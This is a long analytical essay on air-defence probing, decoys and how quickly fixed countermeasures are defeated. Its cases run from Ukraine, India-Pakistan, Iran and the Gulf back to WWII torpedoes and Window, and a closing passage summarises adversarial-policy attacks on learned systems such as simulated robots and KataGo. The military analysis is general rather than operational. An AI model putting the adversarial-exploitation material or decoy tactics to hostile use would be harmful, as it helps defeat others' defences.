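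Interceptor drones can climb high enough to reach these targets, and are cheap enough to use against decoys. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine flew nearly 55 per cent more interceptor missions in March 2026 than in February. By May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones. Russian launches then fell, which Harasym and colleagues take as a sign that Ukraine had gained the advantage. Welsch attributes the fall mainly to Russian factories switching to jets.

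Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July. Many interceptors were too slow for them, so Ukraine relied more on aircraft, and by December F-16s accounted for 40 per cent of the jet drones shot down. Russia had used deception to make Ukraine fire expensive missiles, and the jet drones' speed now had the same effect. Russia also gave the Gerbera-2 drone a rear-facing camera to spot approaching interceptors.

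### What Ukraine learned about Russian defences

For the first few days of the war, Russian commanders ordered their air-defence crews to treat everything in the air as friendly, because they feared the crews would shoot down Russian aircraft. Euromaidan Press (2025), quoting RUSI analysts, says Ukrainian drones and aircraft struck Russian columns as a result. Russia then set its air defences to protect important points, and Ukrainian aircraft losses rose immediately. It is unclear from this account whether Ukraine knew of the order or just found that its attacks were working.

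By 2026 Ukraine was sending hundreds of drones into Russia in a night. Russia said it shot down 1,336 on the night of 15 November, according to ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026). Thomas Withington of RUSI said Ukraine had "by and large" learned the secrets of Russia's air defences after years of fighting, which helped it find loopholes. As a rule of thumb, he thought about 10 per cent of drones got through. That would mean roughly 150 got through that night, if the Russian figure is right. Owl Insight considers the Russian figures heavily manipulated, and the figures omit drones that were not stopped.

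Withington was describing what Ukraine learned from attacks, not from drones sent mainly to see how a battery reacts. Ukraine's American MALD decoys come closer to deliberate probing because they are meant to provoke a reaction. But a successful strike on a radar does not show how Ukraine found it. In one January video, a drone hits the guidance radar of an S-300V4 missile battery, and Janes judges the radar "functionally destroyed", though possibly repairable. The video does not show whether a decoy, a satellite or a scout had located it.

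### Dummy launchers

Defenders can exploit an attacker's search for targets by placing dummy weapons on the ground. In 2022 Russian forces wasted ammunition on dummies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher, according to RUSI research reported in The Mirror's *Fresh large-scale attack by Russia 'imminent'* (2022). A Russian Lancet drone also hit a dummy Su-25 attack aircraft. The War Zone's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy* reports that Russian outlets first presented video of the strike as the destruction of a real Su-25. A good dummy can therefore make the attacker waste a weapon and overcount the defender's losses.

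Russia also uses decoys to exploit a Ukrainian routine. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators look for the gun or launcher. A spokesman for Ukraine's 42nd Brigade told Defense Express that Russian troops leave a dummy rocket launcher where it is easy to see and hide the real one nearby (*russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*). In another case, they half-camouflaged a wrecked tank to look like the one that had fired, while the working tank sat in a better shelter nearby.

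Decoys rely on operators accepting the first plausible target. According to the Snake Island Institute, operators now compare data from several sensors, watch how a target behaves and check it against databases. These checks take time, during which a real launcher can drive away.

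## Air-defence probing in South Asia, the Caucasus and the Middle East

Russia and Ukraine have had years to study each other's air defences, but India and Pakistan fought for only four days in May 2025. Each sent drones that the other described as bait for its radars, and each later said its crews had not taken it.

The fighting began after militants killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and, early on 7 May, struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. It did not attack Pakistan's air defences, probably to show restraint, according to *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig, 2026). Pakistan then shot down several Indian aircraft.

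ThePrint's *IAF achieved air superiority in Op Sindoor, forced Pakistan to seek ceasefire* (2026) quotes a study by the Swiss historian Adrien Fontanellaz, who traces part of this setback to India's apparent assumption that Pakistan would still not fire at aircraft outside its own airspace, as it had refrained from doing in the past. Some Indian pilots were tens of kilometres from the border when Pakistan fired at them. Indian intelligence had also put the range of Pakistan's Chinese-made PL-15 missiles at 150 km, but some flew 200 km.

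### Pakistani drones and Indian radars

According to Fontanellaz, Pakistan launched over 300 drones on the night of 7 May and about 600 the next night, then made a still larger attack on 9 May. Some drones were meant to make Indian radars switch on so Pakistani electronic intelligence could locate them. Armed drones flew among or behind the cheap ones, ready to attack any battery that revealed itself. Israel used a similar sequence in 1982, but had first spent months recording the Syrian radars.

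The Indians kept only a few radars on and combined their data with camera data and civilian reports. They switched on a missile battery's own radar only briefly, when a target was well within range, and moved batteries that were at risk of detection. Guns shot down more than half of the drones. Fontanellaz concludes that Pakistan failed to map the Indian defences. Ladwig largely agrees but adds that low-flying drones still exploited gaps in coverage along the Kashmir border.

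The purpose of the drones is less certain than this account suggests. The Embassy of India, Rabat's *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025) quotes an Indian officer at the official briefing on 9 May as saying only that their "possible purpose" was to test air defences and gather intelligence. Pakistan denied sending any drones before the last night. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the most careful early reconstruction, finds unequivocal evidence that Indian guns and missiles were fired on both earlier nights, but no pictures of drone wreckage from the following mornings. Pakistan very probably attacked on those nights, but the firing does not show how many drones it sent.

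Fontanellaz says the third attack concentrated on air bases and the nearby batteries of the S-400, a Russian-made long-range missile system. This is weak evidence that Pakistan had learned from the first two attacks, because the S-400 had already been a priority target on the second night and an air base is an obvious place to look for a battery.

In The News' *How Pakistan thwarted India's attempt to destroy its air defences* (2025), an unnamed Pakistani defence source claimed a clearer success. The source said that Pakistan's Yiha-III attack drones transmitted the positions of the Indian batteries firing at them, and that a fighter then destroyed an S-400 radar at Adampur. The Stimson Center found almost no evidence for this. Pakistani officers spoke of "loads of pictures" of Indian targets, but no picture of a disabled S-400 has emerged.

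In The Free Press Journal's *Pakistan deployed spies, sleeper cells to locate India's S-400*, a retired Indian air marshal says that Pakistan used foreign satellite data as well as drones to locate the radar, and tried to use agents inside India. Even a confirmed hit would therefore not show that drones had found it.

### Indian decoys and silent Pakistani radars

On the morning of 8 May, India attacked Pakistani air defences with Harpy and Harop drones, Israeli-made weapons that can circle while they look for a target. The Harpy homes in on radar signals, while the Harop can also use a camera.

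Indian officials later described a more elaborate trick. The Week's *Inside India's SEAD mission* (2025) cites a news agency report that India sent drones disguised as fighters, waited for Pakistan's radars to come on, and then attacked. An official quoted in Odisha Bytes' *India Sent In Dummy Aircraft With False Radar Signature* said the dummies imitated Rafale and MiG-29 fighters. He said Pakistan activated all its Chinese-made, long-range HQ-9 batteries and moved some to new positions, and Harops then caused their "total destruction".

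Some physical evidence suggests that India used decoys. Wreckage consistent with British-made Banshee target drones turned up in several parts of Pakistan, and both the Stimson Center and the Air and Space Power Centre (2025), an Australian air force institute, think India probably used them as decoys on 8 May. But The Week links the dummy aircraft to the strikes on air bases two days later. The wreckage also cannot show whether a Pakistani crew switched on a radar in response.

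The claim of total destruction is almost certainly false. According to Fontanellaz, the Indian air force claimed that it hit at least one HQ-9 battery on 8 or 9 May, and destroyed one missile battery and two radars on the ground on 10 May.

Pakistan says its crews turned their radars off. The News' source says they jammed most of the drones and shot down others with guns. The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025), whose account is close to the Pakistani version, adds that the crews set up decoy radars to attract the Harops and held back their missiles to avoid revealing the batteries. Quwa's *2025 Indian-Pakistani Conflict* (2025) cites a Pakistani military source who claimed that some Harops carried receivers to record radar signals and send them back to India for use in a larger attack.

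The News' source says the guns' own radars were off, but The Diplomat describes a gun guided by a Skyguard radar. Different batteries may have followed different orders, and crews can also aim some guns optically.

Fontanellaz, whose account otherwise favours India, agrees that several undamaged Pakistani radars stopped transmitting. He counts this as an Indian success because it sharply reduced Pakistan's view of its own airspace. Pakistan's crews faced the same choice between transmitting and staying silent as those in Serbia and Ukraine. The two sides disagree more about whether silence was worth the lost radar coverage than about whether the radars went silent.

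Early on 10 May, India hit Pakistani air bases with cruise missiles and other long-range weapons. The silent radars may have helped the missiles get through, but Indian cruise missiles had also reached their targets on 7 May, before India attacked any radars. The attacks on Pakistan's defences therefore probably did more to protect Indian aircraft than to help the missiles. The Stimson Center found no sign that, on 10 May, Pakistan repeated its earlier success against Indian aircraft.

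### Drone counts and visible damage

Reported numbers of Indian drones vary widely. Ahmad (2026), a researcher at a Pakistani air-power institute, writes that India launched 78 in the first two days, while The News' source gives over 200 for the whole conflict.

| Source | Drones sent | Drones stopped | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pakistan against India** | | | |
| Embassy of India, Rabat | 300 to 400 on 8–9 May | "a number" | not given |
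| ThePrint, quoting Fontanellaz | over 300 on 7–8 May, about 600 on 8–9 May | more than half, by guns alone | none to the S-400 at Adampur |
| Stimson Center | no count of its own | not given | limited, at four sites, as India admitted |
| The Diplomat | one wave, on 10 May | not given | not given |
| **India against Pakistan** | | | |
| The Diplomat | 30, then 48, then a third wave | 29 of the first 30 | partial damage, four soldiers injured |
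| The News | over 200 on 7–10 May | most, by jamming | not given |
| Ahmad | 78 in two days | not given | no drone reached its target on 10 May |
| ThePrint, quoting Fontanellaz | not given | 25 on one morning, by Pakistan's count | at least two radars |

Some of these figures are less independent than they look. The Diplomat says India launched 48 drones in its second wave, but the Stimson Center gives 48 as the number Pakistan claimed to have shot down. If a writer uses Pakistan's claim as the number launched, its air defence appears to have stopped every drone.

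The Diplomat also doubts the Indian counts, because a border force spokesman claimed 413 drones in the state of Rajasthan alone. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, which summarises Fontanellaz's study, gives a total of more than 1,000 Pakistani drones. The first two waves he describes already add up to about 900, so that total seems low if the third wave was really the largest.

Commercial satellite images confirm that India hit most of the air bases it named. The evidence that it damaged the radars at Chunian and Pasrur is weaker. In May 2025 the Stimson Center knew of no commercial images confirming damage there, although India had released its own. Fontanellaz later described the loss of both radars as visually documented, and Ladwig also cites open-source images. New images may have appeared, or these accounts may rely on India's.

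The sources also disagree about when India hit these radars. Fontanellaz says 8 or 9 May, but an Indian air marshal listed both sites among the targets of the night of 9–10 May. If the air marshal was right, the loss of the radars cannot have blinded Pakistan before that night's attack.

Pakistan admitted that a drone injured four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment on 8 May, which is the best evidence of damage to its defences that day. India says it neutralised a radar in Lahore that morning. The Stimson Center found no images of significant damage on the Indian side. But the warhead on Pakistan's Yiha-III drone is at most about a tenth the size of an Indian cruise missile's, so it could damage a radar without leaving a mark visible from space.

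### Azerbaijan's An-2 biplanes

In its 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan converted some of its An-2s, slow Soviet biplanes designed in the 1940s, to fly without a crew and used them as bait. The usual explanation is that Armenian air-defence crews would switch on their radars and fire at the biplanes, and drones circling nearby would then attack the batteries. Armenian forces shot down several An-2s and published footage, so Azerbaijan almost certainly used them.

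The decoys' effect is poorly documented. Naik and Fontanellaz (2026), in *When Strategy Met Geopolitics*, list decoys alongside drones, jamming, helicopters and long-range artillery in the operation that neutralised much of Armenia's air defences. They do not identify the An-2 or attribute the loss of any particular battery to decoys. Azerbaijan's drone videos, like Ukraine's, show hits on launchers but not how the operators found them.

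The An-2 could carry a bomb, just as some Russian decoy drones now carry warheads, so firing at one was not necessarily a mistake.

### Iran's attacks on Israel

When Iran first attacked Israel directly, in April 2024, it launched about 170 drones before most of its missiles. The drones' speed is enough to explain that order, so the order alone doesn't show that they were a probe. Army Recognition's *What Iran has fired at Gulf states since U.S. Operation Epic Fury* gives the cruising speed of Iran's Shahed drones as about 180 km/h, so they need five and a half hours to fly 1,000 km. A ballistic missile covers that distance in roughly ten minutes, so the drones have to leave more than five hours earlier for both to arrive together.

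Arriving together would fit an attempt to overwhelm Israel's defences. Showing that the drones were also a probe would require evidence that Iran recorded Israel's response and changed a later attack because of it. In October 2024 Iran fired only ballistic missiles, and more of them got through. Iran may have decided that slow drones gave Israel too much warning, but it also used faster missiles, which could explain why more got through.

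The 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 provides better evidence of learning. Ynet's *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war* reports that Iran moved from night barrages of 30 or more missiles to smaller daytime salvos from many launch sites. It also varied the time between salvos and aimed at cities far apart. JINSA, a Washington research group that republished the article, found that 8 per cent of missiles got through in the first six days and 16 per cent in the second half of the war.

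Iran could have learned this from its ordinary attacks, without sending anything mainly as a probe. It also began using more advanced missiles, which would have raised the share getting through even with unchanged tactics. On 22 June, its best day, 10 of 27 missiles hit Israel. If each missile had a 16 per cent chance of hitting, 10 or more hits would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 salvos of that size. That figure is misleading, however, because 22 June was chosen for its exceptional result and missiles fired together do not succeed or fail independently.

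Israel's interception figures are hard to reconcile with JINSA's. Daily Alert's *Through Trial and Error, Iran Found Gaps in Israel's Air Defenses* (2025) reports that the Israeli military claimed a rate of 90 to 95 per cent during the war and 86 per cent afterwards. The later figure implies that 14 per cent of missiles were not intercepted. For JINSA's rates of 8 and 16 per cent to average 14 per cent, Iran would have had to fire three-quarters of its missiles in the second half of the war. It fired fewer as the war went on, so the two sets of figures probably measure different things.

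To save interceptors, defenders predict where a missile will land and may let it pass if it seems likely to hit empty ground. Breaking Defense (2026) explains that a warhead that manoeuvres late in its flight makes this prediction harder, so the defence may not fire at it. An attacker who already knows this rule can exploit it with such a warhead, without first probing the defences to discover it.

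Israel's attack on Iranian defences in June 2025 is a poor example of probing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Air and Missile Defenses in the June 2025 Israel-Iran War* (2025) says Israel destroyed early-warning radars in its opening strikes and quickly gained control of the air. It suggests the Iranian command system was easy to overwhelm and may have struggled to combine data from old and new radars.

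### Attacks on the Gulf states in 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired drones and missiles at Gulf states that hosted American forces. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) counts 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, then between 190 and 392 weapons a day until 8 March. An attacker probing the defences first would more likely have started with a smaller attack. CSIS describes the first wave as an attempt to saturate the defences and the later ones as a way to wear them down.

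The order of arrival also suggests that the drones were not probing the defences for missiles in the same attack. Army Recognition explains that ballistic missiles arrive first and force the defenders to use their best interceptors, before the slower drones come in low. The drones might still have gathered information for the next day.

By 30 March Iran had fired almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shaheds at the Gulf states, which had used at least 2,400 interceptors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). Firing the usual two interceptors at each ballistic missile would account for about 2,400. The drones may have made the interceptor shortage worse, but these totals don't show that they did.

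Iran hit several important radars. The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to a large early-warning radar in Qatar on the first day. A Washington Post review in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that Iran also hit Patriot equipment in Bahrain and Kuwait, and radars and other equipment of THAAD, an American missile defence system, in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates.

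Iran could have found some of these targets without drones. The radar in Qatar was a fixed installation. The Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Blinding US Eyes in the Middle East* (2026) shows that a satellite company had published an image of the THAAD battery in Jordan on 16 February, 12 days before the war. Bloomberg Government described Iran's strikes as increasingly effective by the end of March. Iran might have been learning, but damaged radars and a shortage of interceptors would have had the same effect.

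The number of targets also led to friendly fire. CSIS reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es after misidentifying them as hostile. Defenders can therefore shoot down friendly aircraft when the sky is crowded, whether or not the attacker intended this.

### Judging reports from recent wars

To show that a decoy worked, a researcher needs to know when a radar came on and what its crew thought they were seeing. The armed forces involved hold the records of this and have good reasons to keep them secret, so outsiders have to rely on wreckage, satellite images and official claims.

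Official claims often leave out failures. The Press Information Bureau's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), an Indian government account from 14 May, said India carried out all its strikes without losing any assets. India's most senior officer later said in an interview that what mattered was not "the jet being down" but why it was down. Pakistan officially claimed that India had lost six aircraft, and Ahmad gives seven. Fontanellaz found visible evidence for three, and the Stimson Center for up to four.

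The Gulf states' early figures need similar caution. Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026* that the United Arab Emirates claimed to have intercepted every ballistic missile on the first day except five that fell in the sea. The damage at two THAAD sites there shows that serious losses can occur despite a high interception rate, but it does not disprove the claim, because drones or later missiles could have caused the damage.

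ThePrint, Theatrum Belli and much of Ladwig's chapter draw on Fontanellaz, so their agreement adds little evidence. He also contributed to a joint publication with an Indian air-power institute to mark the operation's first anniversary, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, though it does not make his findings wrong. Two reports of 10 hits from 27 missiles may also share a source, although Israel Hayom's *Did Iran find a way to overcome Israel's missile shield* (2025) attributes the figure to an Israeli institute and Daily Alert attributes it to JINSA.

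Satellite images are the best independent check, but governments can restrict them. Aris (2026) reports in *Satellites show extent of Iranian precision strikes* that the American government limited access to commercial images of the Middle East after they revealed damage to its bases. Images can also be inconclusive. The Aviationist (2026) could not tell from photographs taken on the ground whether the radar in Qatar was repairable.

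Claims are more credible when they embarrass the side making them, such as Pakistan's report of damaged equipment, or when both sides agree on them, such as the silence of Pakistan's radars. Recent reports can also establish within days which weapons each side used, which took years in some older wars. Learning what the radar crews saw may take much longer.

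## How quickly fixed countermeasures were defeated

In September 1943 the Canadian navy began work on a decoy against a new German torpedo and tested it at sea the next day. Scientists did not fully explain until after the war why decoys of this kind worked so well. The Allied response took a day if measured to the sea test, or nearly two years if measured to the full explanation.

Three intervals therefore need to be dated separately. The time to understand runs from a weapon's first use until the opponent knows which of its features are fixed. The time to invent runs from then until the opponent has a counter that works, and the time to spread runs from then until most units that need the counter have it. These steps can overlap or change order, because an army may understand a weapon before facing it, or find a counter without knowing why it works.

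### The acoustic torpedo

German U-boats fired the T-5 torpedo mainly at the warships that escorted convoys. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American technical study completed after Germany surrendered, explains how it worked. The torpedo ran straight for 500 metres, then steered using two underwater microphones in its nose, one picking up sound from the left and the other from the right. When the sound on one side exceeded the other by a set margin, the rudder swung hard to that side, so the torpedo weaved towards the loudest noise ahead of it. This was usually a ship's propellers, but the steering responded in the same way to any other noise at the same frequencies.

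The Allies knew of an acoustic torpedo by early 1943, and by May the British had estimates of its speed and turning circle. They also had a possible decoy in the pairs of steel bars that minesweepers already towed, which banged together in the water and made more noise than a ship. By July the United States was producing a version for escorts, the FXR.

The Germans first used the torpedo on 20–22 September against two Atlantic convoys. The convoys lost six merchant ships and three escorts, at least two of the escorts to acoustic torpedoes. Legion Magazine reports that Canada began work on its own noisemaker, CAT, on 21 September and was distributing 400 sets within days.

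Nobody yet knew what the torpedo would do once it reached a decoy noisemaker. It was likely to overtake the noisemaker and pass over it, with the ship straight ahead. The torpedo would turn back if it could still detect the noise behind it, but otherwise it would go on and hit the ship. The British therefore towed two noisemakers side by side so that the torpedo could always detect at least one, but this equipment was clumsy and hard to produce. The Americans plotted the torpedo's likely paths under different assumptions and settled on one noisemaker about 200 yards behind the ship.

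American scientists tested this choice by rebuilding the microphones of an earlier torpedo, the T-4, from a prisoner's description. Their copy was at most 28 decibels less sensitive astern than ahead, a ratio of about 600 in sound power, and a loud noisemaker could overcome that difference. In June 1944 the US Navy captured the submarine U-505 with two T-5s on board. These were 42 decibels less sensitive astern than ahead, a ratio of about 16,000, so using a single noisemaker looked much less safe.

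But the noisemaker worked well in October, when the Americans observed 20 runs with the captured torpedoes. Near the noisemaker, the torpedoes swung widely from side to side and never passed straight over it. The main danger was a shot from almost dead ahead, which could hit the ship on its way to the noisemaker. After the war, scientists found that the rudder responded to a difference of 2 or 3 decibels when the torpedo was picking up a ship's noise, but could need more than 12 close to the noisemaker's clattering pipes, so the torpedo turned too late. The noisemaker's designers had not known of this weakness.

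So the Allies had a rough understanding of the torpedo, and a usable counter, before its first attack. Most of the delay was in getting noisemakers onto ships, since the FXR reached general use on larger American escorts only around January 1944. The noisemakers also limited a ship's speed and turns, interfered with its sonar and let a submarine hear it from farther away.

By the end of the war, Allied analysts had attributed 32 hits on anti-submarine ships to the torpedo, and only seven of those ships were towing noisemakers. This is limited evidence that the noisemakers worked, because the analysts did not know how many torpedoes had missed, or how many of the ships they missed were towing noisemakers.

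The Germans had even worse information. According to familyheritage.ca's *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs*, U-boat commanders claimed to have sunk 12 escorts in the September battle, four times the true number, and Admiral Dönitz concluded that attacks on convoys were practical again. These figures gave the German navy little reason to change its torpedo.

### Patriot and missiles that change course

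A missile that falls towards its target without swerving follows a curve that a computer can predict. In *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective*, Tyshchenko (2025) quotes the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat as saying that Patriot engages ballistic missiles in automatic mode. Its software calculates where the interceptor will meet the target, and a missile that swerves on its way down makes that point harder to calculate.

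If a missile flying at 1,500 metres per second turns by two degrees five seconds before the predicted interception, it will end up about 260 metres from the predicted point. The interceptor can correct its own course, but Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) explains that Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor has to collide with the warhead, so even a small remaining error means a miss.

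Ukraine received its first Patriots in spring 2023. TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* reports that Ihnat spoke publicly about the manoeuvring missiles in May 2025, and that the US Defense Intelligence Agency later confirmed the problem. It is not known when Russia worked out how to exploit Patriot's predictions, or what information it used. Missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, quoted by Firstpost, says manufacturers often use interception data to improve their missiles, and that Russia could have changed the guidance without expensive new hardware. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation reported in autumn 2025 that Russia's army was continuously collecting information on where Ukrainian batteries were and how long they took to reload.

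Russia may not have needed to invent anything. RUSI's *Iskander* cites a 2019 Russian article that already described the Iskander-M, Russia's main ballistic missile, as constantly changing course, especially near the target.

The best-known evidence that the change worked is a sudden fall in interceptions in September 2025. The Financial Times reported the fall, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025) relayed the report. Later figures come mostly from Marcus Welsch's monthly monitor, including *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (2026) and *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIII* (2026). The autumn 2026 figures come from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

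| Period | Ballistic missiles intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 37% or 44% | Ukrainska Pravda; Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| September 2025 | 6% | Ukrainska Pravda |
| 1–24 October 2025 | 18% | RUSI |
| January 2026 | 40% | Welsch |
| February 2026 | 30% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| March 2026 | about 35% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| April 2026 | 17% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
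| May 2026 | 26% | Welsch |
| June 2026 | 41% | Welsch |
| July 2026 | 28% | Welsch |
| September to late November 2026 | 8% | The New Voice of Ukraine |

The interception rate twice recovered to about 40 per cent, whereas it should have stayed low if the new flight paths had simply defeated Patriot. September 2025 was also a small sample. By the figures in Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol IX*, Russia fired only about 38 ballistic missiles that month, so a rate of 6 per cent means about two interceptions. One more raid like the one that summer in which Ukraine shot down all eight missiles would have raised the rate to 22 per cent.

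Interceptions also came in clusters. From June to September 2025, RUSI counts 67 interceptions out of 179 missiles, or 37 per cent, but Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the 50 attacks. If each missile had independently had a 37 per cent chance of being intercepted, we would expect at most about 31 attacks with no interceptions, even if every attack had consisted of a single missile. The result evidently depended a great deal on whether one of Ukraine's Patriot batteries, of which it had only about six, was in range and loaded.

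The supply of interceptors explains much of the change in Ukraine's interception rate in 2026. The January recovery may have followed a delivery of PAC-3s, and the April fall came after the war with Iran had used up many of them. Over three large raids, the rate fell from 44 per cent on 15 June to 17 per cent on 2 July and zero on 6 July. Russia is unlikely to have improved its missiles that much in three weeks.

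By autumn the shortage was severe. President Zelenskyy said Ukraine was receiving 12 Patriot interceptors a month. At two per target, those could stop at most six of the roughly 120 missiles Russia was launching each month, or about 5 per cent.

The 8 per cent figure for that autumn is probably slightly too low. It divides 26 interceptions by an estimated 331 launches, 83 of them of hypersonic missiles. But its interception counts for September and October match only the Iskander-M and KN-23 missiles listed as intercepted in two summaries by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). The summaries also list nine intercepted Zircons, which are hypersonic, and including them raises the rate to about 11 per cent.

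The new flight paths probably still mattered. RUSI finds that interceptions in areas with Patriots had been falling since about 2024, well before the worst shortages. It considers steeper dives, like those Russia was using by July 2026, a plausible cause because they make a missile faster, which lets it turn more sharply. Doubling its speed quadruples the force available for turning. But the PAC-3 has hit faster targets in tests, so RUSI suggests that better decoys may also have contributed. It is not publicly known whether Patriot's makers have adapted its software in response.

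### Why Britain held back Window

A side may delay using a countermeasure if it expects the enemy to respond quickly. Britain had developed Window, strips of foil dropped from aircraft, by early 1942, but held it back until the bombing of Hamburg in July 1943 because it feared that German bombers would use similar strips against British radar. Germany had developed its own foil, called Düppel, and withheld it for the same reason, so each side was hiding a technique that the other already had.

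The delay in using Window is easier to defend on other grounds. RAF losses began to rise again within ten days of its first use, so its full benefit was brief and worth more to a larger force. By July 1943, Bomber Command had many more four-engined bombers than in early 1942, and Germany had far fewer bombers to send against Britain. But crews flew for more than a year without Window although it was ready.

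### Seven replies compared

The dates below show when a counter is known to have existed or worked, so some counters may have appeared earlier. The dates for the older cases come from accounts already described.

| What was fixed | First used | Opponent understood it | First working counter | General use | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic torpedo steered by loudness | September 1943 | In outline by May 1943, in detail from August 1944 | Noisemakers, by September 1943 | About January 1944 | *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*; Legion Magazine |
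| Window strips cut to jam known radar frequencies | July 1943 | Before first use | Fighters hunting freely, August 1943 | New radar on most fighters by early 1944 | Government of Canada |
| SA-2 needed a transmitting radar | July 1965, over North Vietnam | Partly before 1965 | Wild Weasel attack, December 1965 | Jamming pods, from late 1966 | Hewitt; Nalty |
| Jamming pods covered set frequencies | Late 1966 | Not known | Radars on a lower frequency, by November 1967 | Not known | Nalty |
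| Sagger needed steering all the way | October 1973, in the Sinai | Within days | Lookouts and fire at the launch point, by mid-October | Not known | CIA |
| SA-6 crews had to transmit | October 1973, against Israel | By January 1974, at least in outline | June 1982 | June 1982 | Ivry |
| Patriot predicted a meeting point | Spring 2023, in Ukraine | Not known | Manoeuvring missiles, by May 2025 | Not known | TWZ; RUSI |

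Frequent fighting gives the losing side more chances to learn. Israeli tank crews faced the Sagger every day. Israel's attack in the Bekaa came nine years after its trouble with the SA-6, and most of those years passed without a major war, though Israel also needed time to build new equipment.

Seeing results quickly also helps a force adapt. German controllers knew on the first night that Window had filled their radar screens with false echoes, whereas a U-boat crew underwater could easily misjudge whether a torpedo had hit.

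Captured equipment mainly improves knowledge of the details. Before the capture of U-505, Allied scientists had to rely on prisoners, one of whom wrongly said that the acoustic torpedo's microphones were along its sides. Estimates of the frequency it listened to were also much too low. Secrecy can delay such discoveries. According to WW2DB, when the Germans left their French submarine bases in 1944, they gave the highest priority to removing acoustic torpedoes and the facilities for testing them. But the Americans were developing their own homing torpedo and had already studied how to counter one.

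Close contact between users and engineers speeds up invention, as the Canadian decoy shows, but it does less to speed up the supply of new equipment, which depends on factories and on how many units need it. Production also limits responses that require more ammunition. Lockheed Martin delivered just over 600 of the newest PAC-3 interceptors in 2025 and does not expect to be able to make 2,000 a year until the end of 2030. Changes in tactics or software can spread much faster. Bomb-makers in Iraq could also adapt more cheaply than the Americans could replace their jammers.

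The table probably makes armed forces look faster than they usually are. Historians remember the noisemaker that took a day to build, but seldom the ideas that failed. The American torpedo study is unusual in listing some of these failures, including nets, rotating barriers and explosive streamers meant to set the torpedo off early, none of which the navy ever issued. A weapon that nobody countered has no end date, so it can't be included in this kind of comparison.

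The starting dates are also uncertain. Patriot's could be its first combat in 1991 instead of its arrival in Ukraine, and the SA-2's could be well before Vietnam. Even with agreed dates, an average would combine about a week for the Sagger with more than eight years for the SA-6, so it would be a poor guide to either.

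## What carries over to learned autonomous systems and what does not

In all seven cases above, the weakness came from something engineers had designed or crews had practised. Many newer drones and cameras use software that learned its responses from examples. Opponents can exploit this software too, but its weaknesses are harder to foresee, and the experience of radar crews and bomber pilots is only a partial guide to them.

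### Written rules and learned policies

The imaginary battery that switched on its radar at 41.5 km followed a rule with one number. Its commander knew what the battery would do on either side of that distance and could change the distance in a minute. A learned policy is a mapping from observations to actions that a machine acquired by training. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values that no person chose. The owner can test how often the network gives the right answer, but can't read through the values to find the cases where it will give a wrong one.

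A learned policy can still be very predictable. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that standard practice in safety-critical work is to test a system and then freeze it, so that further learning does not introduce new faults. A frozen network responds to the same input the same way every time or, if its design includes chance, with the same odds. An opponent who finds an input that makes it fail can keep using that input until somebody changes the network.

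A learned system is more likely to fail when an input is out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* gives the example of a weapon that can recognise a tank on a sunny day but perhaps not in fog, in snow or behind a tree. An enemy can also search for the most damaging inputs, instead of relying on those that weather produces by accident.

### The robot that lost to an opponent lying down

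Gleave and colleagues ran such a search with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had already trained the robots by self-play, in which each side practises against earlier versions of the other, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner unchanged and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many. The new blocker could observe what the runner did but had no access to the network that controlled the runner.

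The new blocker never learned to stand up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner often fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86 per cent of the games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal one. When the runner could not see the blocker's position, it won 99 per cent of the time, so the sight of the blocker's body was evidently causing the falls.

In this game, blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of the time, so odd behaviour alone was rarely enough to beat the runner. In a penalty shoot-out, however, such opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of the time. The attack did much worse against four-legged robots, possibly because an opponent with fewer joints has fewer ways to affect what its victim observes.

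### The trap that KataGo missed

The robots played below human level, so they might have failed only because they were poorly trained. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They could run a copy of KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but could not inspect its internal values.

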